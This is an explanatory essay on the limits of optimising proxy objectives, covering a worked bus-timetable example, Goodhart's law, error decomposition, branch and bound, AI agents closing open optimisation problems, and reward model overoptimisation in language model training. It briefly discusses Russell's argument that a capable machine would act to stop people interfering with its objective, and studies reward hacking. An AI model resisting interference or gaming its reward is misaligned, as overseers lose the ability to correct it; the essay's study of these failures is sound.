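# Limits of optimising specified objectives with advanced AI systems

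## What it means to optimise an objective, and where the result can fall short

Optimisation means choosing the best item from a set of possibilities, as measured by a numerical rule. Route-finding software optimises routes, and transport firms optimise schedules. AI systems often involve optimisation at two stages. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to improve a score, and the trained model may then search for plans, designs or answers that do well on a measure someone gives it. The result can fall short because the system does not get close enough to the best available score, or because the item with the best score is not useful to the people relying on it.

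An objective function is a rule that gives each possible solution a number. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimising as choosing an x from a set of objects M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is the objective function and x is the optimum. Where lower numbers are better, as with costs or delays, the inequality is reversed. A person has to supply both M, the set of allowed solutions, and f before any computer starts work, and the optimum is best only relative to those two choices. Carissimo and Korecki complain that people often blame disappointing results on a lack of computing power and turn to a bigger method. They think the trouble can also lie in the model of the world behind M, in the choice of f, or in the way that optimising something changes it.

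### A bus timetable

Take an invented city with two bus routes, A and B, and enough money for 12 departures an hour between them. A thousand people an hour ride the buses. In the mornings 90 per cent of them take route A and in the afternoons 70 per cent, which makes 80 per cent over the day. Passengers turn up at random, so on average they wait half the gap between buses, or 30/n minutes on a route with n evenly spaced buses an hour. The planner wants the lowest average waiting time. If a is the number of buses on route A, the objective function is

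$$f(a) = 0.8 \times \frac{30}{a} + 0.2 \times \frac{30}{12-a}$$

The allowed solutions are the eleven ways of splitting 12 buses with at least one on each route. These are the five that matter, with waits in minutes:

| Buses an hour, A / B | Wait on A | Wait on B | Average, whole day | Average, mornings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 7 / 5 | 4.29 | 6.00 | 4.63 | 4.46 |
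| 8 / 4 | 3.75 | 7.50 | **4.50** | 4.13 |
| 9 / 3 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 4.67 | **4.00** |
| 10 / 2 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 5.40 | 4.20 |

The optimum is eight buses on A and four on B, with an average wait of 4.5 minutes.

People in the city want to get to work without much bother. That is the true objective, meaning what people want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The planner gives the software a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the true one. Average waiting time is a sensible proxy because people dislike waiting, but the timetable can still fall short of the true objective in at least four ways.

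The software may miss the optimum. This is unlikely with eleven candidates, but with 40 routes and 400 departures an hour there are more than 10^50 ways to divide the buses. The formula above has a shortcut that avoids checking them all, but it may stop working once the planner adds connections between routes and drivers' shifts. The software may then return something like the even split, at 5.0 minutes instead of 4.5. The planner might never find out, because a result of 5.0 doesn't show that 4.5 was possible.

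The passenger sample may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the city's counters work only in the mornings. The best split on their figures is nine and three, with a predicted wait of 4.0 minutes. Over the whole day, passengers on that timetable wait 4.67 minutes, which is forty seconds more than predicted and ten seconds more than under the best split for the whole day. Counting on more mornings would not help, because the sample would still leave out passengers who travel later in the day.

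Crowding is a different kind of problem because the planner left it out of the objective. Say a bus has room for 100 people. Under the eight-and-four optimum, 900 morning riders share eight buses on route A, about 112 to a bus. Under nine and three, no bus carries more than 100 at any time of day. This adds ten seconds to the average wait, which most passengers would probably accept, but the software cannot make that trade when f contains only waiting. Nine and three is also the split that the bad survey produced, so the planner's two mistakes happened to offset each other. A worse score on a proxy is therefore not always a worse result.

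Finally, riders may change their travel once the city publishes the timetable. If route B now has a bus every fifteen minutes instead of every ten, some of its passengers will stop using it. If 100 of its 200 passengers start driving instead, the average wait among the remaining 900 riders is (800 × 3.75 + 100 × 7.5) / 900, or 4.17 minutes. The score has improved because half the people with the longest waits have left. A planner who recounts the passengers and optimises again will now move another bus from B to A, which lowers the average to 4.07 minutes and increases the gap between buses on route B to twenty minutes. More of its riders may then leave.

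### Russell's standard model

In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes a standard model of AI in which people build machines to optimise a fixed, known objective and consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. A route planner, for example, may search for the shortest route to a destination. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Russell sees the same approach in other fields, where control theorists minimise cost functions and economists maximise welfare.

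Russell grants that the model has been very successful but thinks it is unworkable for most of what people will want from AI, because there is very little chance of specifying an objective "completely and correctly" outside the laboratory. Puzzles and board games are exceptions because their rules define winning. Recommending a medical treatment is more typical. The relevant preferences are those of the patient, the family, doctors, insurers, the hospital and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all at the start.

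A planner unsure how much riders mind crowding could put a best guess into the formula and optimise that. Russell accepts that this works when nothing more can be learned about what people want. It fails when more evidence can arrive, because a machine with a fixed average guess has no reason to ask riders what they want or to take account of their complaints. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about the objective and letting it learn from people's behaviour, in a formal model called an assistance game.

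How much harm an incomplete objective does depends largely on what the machine can change. Russell allows that the standard model is fine where people can specify everything relevant "within the machine's scope of action". The bus software can only choose among eleven splits, which limits how much crowding it can cause. If it could also close a route, it could shut route B and put all 12 buses on A. The average wait among people who still ride would fall to 2.5 minutes, far better than any split in the table, but 200 people an hour would have no bus. The objective would still be the average wait of whoever rides, but the larger set of solutions contains one that exploits what the planner left out, and a better search is more likely to find it.

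Russell goes further, arguing that the standard model makes it "almost inevitable" that machines will end up in control, since a capable enough machine would act in advance to stop anyone interfering with its objective. This outcome requires both an incomplete objective and a machine with the ability and opportunity to resist people, which timetable software lacks. The more modest claim that omissions do more harm as machines become more capable doesn't depend on machines resisting people, and the closed bus route is enough to illustrate it.

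### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the Bank of England moved away from direct ceilings on bank lending towards interest rates and market operations. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) gives an insider's account of the reform. During that decade central banks increasingly targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank, remarked at a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation.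 The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

This can happen even when the regularity is real. Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a real regularity can still depend on the arrangements in force when the data were gathered. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but restricting those sales would not reduce births. Goodhart's original case is closest to that of the riders who abandoned route B, because in both cases people changed their behaviour under a new policy. AI researchers now use the law more loosely, applying it to omissions like crowding and to overoptimisation, where pushing a proxy too far worsens results on the true objective.

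### Three sources of error

For part of this trouble there is an exact piece of bookkeeping. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), start from the risk of a solution, meaning its average loss over the whole population of cases. For the buses that is the average wait over all passengers, all day. The excess risk is the difference between the risk of the solution somebody ends up with and the lowest risk possible, and they split it into three terms:

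$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Here E is the risk, f* is the best possible solution, and f*_F is the best solution in F, the family under consideration. The solution in F that does best on a sample of n cases is f_n, and the search returns f̃_n. Bottou and Bousquet also average each term over the random choice of sample.

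Approximation error is the loss from searching too narrow a family of solutions. The planner considered only timetables that stay the same all day. Running nine and three in the morning, then seven and five in the afternoon, gives waits of 4.0 and 4.8 minutes, an average of 4.4. If no timetable beats that, the approximation error is 4.5 − 4.4, or 0.10 minutes. Estimation error is the loss from optimising on a sample instead of the whole population. The planner chose nine and three from the morning survey, so the estimation error is 4.67 − 4.50, or 0.17. Optimisation error is the loss from a search that stops short of the best solution on the sample. Suppose the software returns ten and two, which is nearly as good as nine and three on the morning figures (4.2 minutes against 4.0). Over the whole day it gives 5.4 minutes, so the optimisation error is 5.40 − 4.67, or 0.73. The three errors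 add up to one minute of avoidable waiting.

A larger family usually lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, because more candidates can fit the quirks of the sample. More data lowers estimation error but takes longer to process. In the simplest case that Bottou and Bousquet treat, a linear family with d adjustable numbers, estimation error is at most a constant times √(d/n), so halving the bound takes four times the data. When computing time is scarce, a less precise search can be the right choice because it leaves time to process more examples. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model using one random example at a time, was among the worst optimisers Bottou and Bousquet compared but gave some of the best results on new cases.

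Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the same split to argue against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. They argue that this belief is almost surely false because none of the three errors is ever zero in practice. They also treat all three errors as zero or more, but optimisation error can be negative. If the search in the morning survey example stops at eight and four, the result is worse than nine and three on the survey but better over the whole day. The optimisation error is then 4.50 − 4.67, or −0.17, which exactly cancels the estimation error, so the planner reaches the best fixed timetable by stopping its search early. Their conclusion still holds, since no developer can count on errors cancelling, but a negative optimisation error explains why stopping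 a search early sometimes helps.

The decomposition covers two of the bus timetable's four failures. The missed optimum is optimisation error, and the morning survey produces estimation error. However, Bottou and Bousquet assume that the examples are independent draws from the whole population. Morning counts are not, so their bound does not apply to the survey, however large n gets. Maier and colleagues do list biased data among the causes of estimation error.

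The formula measures only waiting time, in minutes, and does not account for crowding. A timetable with an excess risk of zero could therefore still put 112 people on a bus built for 100. Maier and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, misspecification, and argue that no bound on the excess risk limits how far the result can fall short of what the developer intended.

The formula also doesn't account for the riders who switched to driving, because it compares timetables over one fixed population of passengers, and publishing the timetable changed that population. Researchers call this effect performativity. Maier and colleagues expect it to grow as AI systems gain influence over the world their data comes from, but leave it out of their main argument because they consider the existing results too preliminary.

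## Finding proven best solutions to open optimisation problems

Researchers compare optimisation software on public libraries of test problems. Each problem is a file containing an exact objective function, every constraint and all the numbers. There are no passengers to survey or to change their travel in response to the answer, so missing the optimum is the only one of the bus timetable's four possible failures that applies here. Some of these problems had been open for years, meaning that nobody had proved any solution to be the best. In November 2026, AI agents working alone closed several of them, some in well under an hour.

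### Mixed-integer programming

Many of the test problems are mixed-integer linear programs. The objective function and the constraints only add up multiples of the variables, and at least some of the variables have to be whole numbers:

$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \quad x_j \in \mathbb{Z} \text{ for } j \in I$$

Here x is the list of decisions and c holds the cost of one unit of each. Each row of A is a constraint, with its limit in b, and I marks the decisions that must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 represents a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a driver takes a certain shift, and most scheduling, routing and packing problems can be written with enough of these variables. Without the whole-number requirement, this would be an ordinary linear program, which standard software usually solves quickly. But rounding the solution to that linear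 program may break a constraint or give a result far from the best whole-number solution.

Take a van with room for 10 crates and four orders that the driver cannot split:

| Order | Crates | Payment | Payment per crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | £40 | £10 |
| B | 7 | £63 | £9 |
| C | 3 | £24 | £8 |
| D | 5 | £30 | £6 |

If a is 1 when the driver takes order A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other orders, the problem is

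$$\max \; 40a + 63b + 24c + 30d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 4a + 7b + 3c + 5d \le 10, \quad a,b,c,d \in \{0,1\}$$

This is a knapsack problem. A driver who chooses by payment per crate takes A, has no room for B, and adds C, for a total of £64.

Branch and bound is the standard way to find the best load and prove that it is the best. ZIB (2026), a mathematics institute in Berlin, credits the method to Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt (née Doig). The first step is to solve an easier problem in which the driver can split orders. The best load is then all of A and six-sevenths of B, worth £94. Every real load is also a possible load in this easier problem, so no real load can earn more than £94. The optimum therefore lies between £64, the best solution found, and £94, the proven bound. The £30 difference is called the optimality gap.

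B came out as a fraction, so the search splits the problem into loads without B and loads with B. Without B, the easier problem gives A, C and three-fifths of D, worth £82. With B, there is room for three more crates, and filling that space with three-quarters of A brings the total to £93. The bound on the whole problem is the higher of the two values, £93.

Next, the search divides the loads containing B according to whether they also contain A. A and B together need 11 crates, which is too many. B without A leaves exactly enough room for C. That load is worth £87 with nothing split, so it is a real load, and it is the best so far. None of the eight loads without B can be worth more than £82, so the search can discard them all without checking any.

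| Stage | Best load found | Proven bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £64 | £94 | £30 |
| After splitting on B | £64 | £93 | £29 |
| After splitting on A | £87 | £87 | £0 |

Finding a better load raised the lower bound, and ruling out possibilities reduced the upper bound until the two met. Five small calculations were enough for sixteen possible loads. With 60 orders, however, there would be more than 10^18 possible loads, and how many the search can skip depends on how tight the bounds are.

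Someone who studies the problem first can avoid branching here. A and B never fit in the van together, so a + b ≤ 1 is true of every real load. With that constraint added, solving the easier problem gives B and C for £87. Commercial solvers automatically add many constraints of this kind using general recipes. A specialist or an AI agent can also look for constraints that apply only to the specific problem.

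The gap can stay open for years even on small real problems. MINLPLib, a library of problems that allow nonlinear formulas, lists one called 4stufen with only 149 variables. The aim is to minimise the value, and the best known solution has a value of 116,330 while the proven lower bound is 112,657, a gap of about 3 per cent. The known solution may already be the best one, but nobody using it could tell.

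Better solutions are also much easier to check than proofs. Anyone can count the crates in a load and add up the payments, but a proof has to account for every load that nobody tried. This may be part of why records for better solutions are more common. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records*, for example, lists ten new best solutions that a human-designed search method found for open problems, all of which stayed open. An October 2024 release of MIPLIB, the standard library for mixed-integer programs, included 28 better solutions but moved only one problem out of the open category.

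### One agent per problem

In MIPLIB, a problem counts as easy if an off-the-shelf solver can solve it within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. It counts as hard if people have solved it only with longer runs, unusual hardware or special algorithms, and as open if nobody has reported solving it.

*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, 2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on open optimisation problems. Dmitry Rybin, a researcher at AutoKernel, took the problems from four libraries and gave each one to a single agent. The problems covered a range of applications and had between hundreds and millions of variables. Rybin attached the problem file and told the agent to design specialised algorithms to find and prove the best bounds it could. The agents could search the internet. They combined heuristics (methods that look for good solutions without guaranteeing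 the best), tree searches and purpose-made proofs, and used free linear programming software for parts of the work. The average run took 30 minutes.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results of a first series of five MIPLIB problems:

| Problem | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | 11 minutes | Proved optimal |
| bppc6-06 | 20 minutes | Proved optimal |
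| bab3 | 34 minutes | Proved optimal |
| momentum3 | 150 minutes | Better solution and better bound |
| comp12-2idx | 150 minutes | No improvement |

For the packing problem bppc6-06, Astra proved that an existing solution, with a value of 208, was the best possible. The commercial solver Gurobi had found that solution in December 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. A firm already using it would have gained only the knowledge that it could stop looking for a better one. The agents also succeeded on bab3, a large problem about routing vehicles and organising work teams, with 393,800 variables and 23,069 constraints.

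Outside MIPLIB, Rybin chose ten open problems from QPLIB, where the objective function can include squares and products of variables. On MINLPLIB, where formulas can take almost any form, the agents proved much better bounds on open problems than existing software had. They also solved all ten open problems that Rybin selected from SDPLIB, a library of semidefinite programs, in which a matrix built from the variables has to satisfy a condition similar to being non-negative. Solving all ten is less surprising there than it would be in MIPLIB, because semidefinite programs have no whole-number variables, and a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in size and numerical precision.

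The failure on comp12-2idx does little to undermine the word "superhuman" in the title, since no human-designed software had closed that problem either. Rybin's selection of problems is a better reason for caution, because existing solvers had already failed on all of them, so the experiment could not reveal problems where those solvers would beat the agent. Rybin also notes that in a few cases the optimal solution was already in the literature, although the libraries had not recorded it, and an agent with internet access might have come across it.

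Anthropic had obtained similar results two weeks earlier, around the time of its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). According to Rybin, it used 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 on MIPLIB problems. Rybin concludes that one agent and a short run are sufficient. That was true for the problems that a single agent closed, but momentum3 was still open after two and a half hours, and more agents might have made more progress on it.

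*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) compares solvers written by agents with existing ones, which sometimes win. In a job-shop problem, every job has to visit several machines in a set order, and each machine can handle one job at a time. Using only open-source tools and their own code, agents found better schedules than the best published ones in three families of scheduling problems. One agent-written solver, without further changes, improved the schedules for all ten problems in its family and found provably optimal schedules for two of them. When robots also had to carry parts between machines, the agents' solver improved the schedules for seven of ten problems in one set but none in another, where a method built on IBM's CP Optimizer is still better. In this study, agents did best on problems with structure that a general-purpose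 solver does not exploit.

### Programs that have to work on new data

A delivery firm has a new set of orders every morning. It might be able to afford half an hour of an agent's time on each set, but it would probably prefer a program it can reuse. AI models have so far done less well at writing such programs than at finding a proven best solution to a single famous problem.

*FrontierOR* (2026) is a benchmark of 180 tasks from operations research, the field that applies optimisation to logistics, staffing and similar decisions. Each task comes from a paper published between 1992 and 2025. A model reads a description of the task in ordinary language, without the mathematical formulation or the test data, and writes a complete program. The program then runs on five large test datasets, with one processor core and a one-hour limit. It succeeds on a dataset if its solution satisfies every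 constraint and comes within 1 per cent of the value found by the solver Gurobi, in no more time than Gurobi took.

In *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026), the strongest of twelve models, Claude Fable 5, succeeded 39 per cent of the time when writing each program in one go. Claude Fable 5 is older than the model in Anthropic's MIPLIB work. The test is demanding, since a program fails if it takes a minute longer than Gurobi, even if it finds a better solution.

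On the 50 hardest tasks, the best single attempt succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and letting an agent revise its program after seeing scores on practice data raised this to 78 per cent. The 51 per cent is higher than the 39 per cent on all tasks, probably because the developers picked the hard tasks partly for being ones where Gurobi was slow or ran out of time, which gives a competing program longer to match it.

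This way of working is recent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) kept a collection of programs, had a language model propose changes to them, ran the results and built on the ones that scored well. Wang and colleagues note that researchers used it to find new mathematical constructions, and *FrontierOR* includes an open-source copy among the methods it tests. Such a loop needs only a score for each candidate, so it can keep finding better solutions without ever establishing how good the best possible solution is. The agents in the November experiments also worked on the bound.

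Gurobi is also an imperfect standard of comparison. On 52.3 per cent of the large data sets, it reached its one-hour limit before proving its solution optimal (Wang and colleagues put the share at 46 per cent). In those cases, the median gap was 24.3 per cent. A program that scores within 1 per cent of Gurobi may therefore be almost optimal or far from it, and the benchmark cannot show which.

Wang and colleagues are organising a competition that tests the same skill under tighter limits. From 4 January 2027, teams will build agents that write algorithms for 60 of the benchmark's problems, released over four weeks, and in February finalists will work on problems from outside the benchmark. In the main track, the algorithms can use only open-source software and get ten seconds, a minute or five minutes for each set of data. Where a lower value is better, the score is the reference value divided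 by the algorithm's value, up to a maximum of 2. If the reference value is 100, an algorithm that reaches 80 scores 1.25, whether the optimum is 79 or 50. The organisers acknowledge that weak references will inflate scores.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, which people sometimes take to mean that results like these are impossible. Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a yes. "Is there a load worth at least £87?" belongs to NP, because the load itself is the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

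Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every mixed-integer program quickly. Most researchers think P and NP are different, but no one has proved it. This limit applies to every possible algorithm, including any that an AI agent might invent, so better AI would not remove it.

However, the result concerns what happens over all possible inputs as they grow. A single problem such as bab3 cannot be NP-hard, because it has a fixed answer that a one-line program could print. Finding that program is the difficult part, and the theory sets no useful limit on how long this takes for any particular problem.

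The knapsack problem is a good illustration. It is NP-hard, and yet a carrier can usually solve it exactly by filling in a table. Let v(k, w) be the most that the driver can earn from the first k orders with w crates of room. If order k needs s crates and pays p, then

$$v(k, w) = \max\{\, v(k-1, w), \; p + v(k-1, w-s) \,\}$$

where the second option is available only if s ≤ w. The van needs a table of 40 entries. With 10,000 orders and room for 1,000 crates the table has ten million entries, which an ordinary computer fills in quickly. The method becomes slow when the capacity is a number with many digits, because each extra digit makes the table ten times as large. Inputs of that kind are what make the problem NP-hard, and vans do not produce them.

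Size is a poor guide to difficulty in mixed-integer programming generally. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026) collected 148 models with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, and no solver its developers tried could handle all of them. Every solver succeeded on some models that others failed on. An agent that writes a new algorithm for each problem in effect adds a solver built for that problem. This approach did not work on comp12-2idx, and the theory does not guarantee that it will work on the next problem.

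Other supposed limits on computation were also assumptions, and two were disproved in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The simple methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could improve on either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster methods. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

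The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save under 2 per cent of the steps, even if each step took as long as before. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result is important to theorists because arguments that rested on the two assumptions no longer hold, but it changes nothing yet for anyone planning routes. It has no direct bearing on P and NP, since both problems already had methods that count as fast in the technical sense.

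In November, Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI had solved what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, both of which concern linear programming. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges someone might have to follow to get from one corner to another of the many-sided shape that linear constraints enclose. The simplex method, which is widely used to solve linear programs, moves along such edges. The other problem was whether the number of steps needed to solve a linear program can depend only on how many variables and constraints it has, and not on how long its numbers are. Branch and bound solves a linear program at nearly every split, so advances in linear programming could eventually speed it up, although existing software already solves most linear programs quickly.

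### A lower loss and a worse network

Rybin also tried an optimisation problem of a more familiar kind. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, with 50,000 images for training. The agent received a five-layer image-recognition network with 4.6 million adjustable parameters and had to minimise

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i) + 10^{-4} R(w)$$

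Here w is the list of parameters, and p_w(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category y_i of training image x_i. R(w) is a regularisation term, a penalty on large parameters that discourages the network from fitting accidents of the training data. Rybin presented this as a problem of finding upper and lower bounds and did not mention training a neural network. The agent used neither a graphics processor nor the usual training methods.

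The loss fell, and the network classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images was about 70 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the baseline. Accuracy on new images fell while the loss was still improving.

In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, this looks mainly like estimation error, with the training images as the sample. With 92 parameters for every training image, many settings classify the training set perfectly but differ in how they classify other images. The loss can still fall after every training image is classified correctly, because the network can assign higher probabilities to the correct answers. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts that image's contribution to the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the classification. Further search then selects settings based on details of those particular 50,000 photographs.

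The 15-point gap measures this effect imperfectly because the agent and the baseline reached their networks by different methods. The decline during the agent's own run is better evidence because the network, data and objective stayed the same throughout. Rybin also replaced the penalty with one based on the absolute sizes of the parameters, which did not help.

Ordinary training is a cruder search, which helps in several ways. Many researchers think that the random steps of stochastic gradient descent, taken from small starting values, steer it towards settings that also work on new images. Developers often also shift and flip the training images to make the sample larger and more varied. They may also hold back, say, 5,000 images, measure accuracy on them during training, and keep the version of the network that scores best, even if its training loss could go lower. At 85 per cent accuracy,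 a measurement on 5,000 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Picking the best of a few dozen versions can fit the quirks of those images only slightly, whereas adjusting 4.6 million parameters to them would bring back the original problem.

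## Training language models against a learned measure of human approval

The image-recognition network had a clear target because every photograph came with its correct category, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers of language models therefore collect human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and optimise the language model's answers against those predictions. The predictions contain errors, so optimising for the highest score partly selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

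### From comparisons to a score

For each of many prompts, a language model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the standard way to fit it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

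$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. The training loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards each other.

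Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The language model does not change. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model has learned from answers that resemble the starting model's, and its scores may be unreliable for anything very different. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

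$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 1 per cent of the time and the trained model gives it half the time, with all the other answers shrinking in proportion. The divergence is then 1.61. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, and the best solution has a simple form:

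$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With β at 1, training multiplies the probability of an answer, relative to one that scores two points lower, by 7.4. With β at 0.5, it multiplies it by 55. Best-of-n selection needs no explicit penalty because n already limits the drift. Its divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is only 5.9 for a thousand answers.

### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

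Developers had often noticed that too much optimisation made answers worse, but measuring this precisely takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of GPT-3 models to score highly on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, treating its score as the true objective.

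The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

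The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
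| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | **1.00** |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten answers give most of the benefit. Using 60,000 answers instead of 147 costs 400 times as much and loses a third of the gain. If a better reward model halved β and left α unchanged, the peak would be twice as high but would need about 24 million answers, so someone using that model would run out of money long before reaching the peak.

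β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a difference, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This result comes from only two language model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

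Reinforcement learning required much more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. The same divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Their riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates what happens to individual answers. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model also has errors. The curves measure only how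 far the proxy departs from the gold model.

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the overoptimisation.

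### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Errors in the score do not by themselves make true quality peak and then fall as selection increases. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, two points better in true quality, and the other two points are error. More selection still improves the answers, but their true quality rises half as fast as their scores.

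Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than people wanted.

The reward model's errors can also depend on the quality of the answer. In an invented example, half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are poor, with a quality of 0. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for poor ones, perhaps because the reward model was trained on fewer poor answers.

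| Answers kept | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 0.5 | 63% |
| Score above 2 | 50% |
| Score above 4 | 6% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n selection can do worse than picking at random when scoring errors vary most for low-quality answers. Mild selection works because good answers score higher on average. But a very high score requires a large error, and large errors are more common among poor answers.

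Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If errors are normally distributed, an extremely high score is good evidence of quality, because a poor answer would need a very improbable error to reach it. If errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation for such a score is a single enormous error, so the score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues show that, when errors are independent of quality, choosing the highest-scoring of more and more answers moves quality towards the best possible if errors are normal, but back to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

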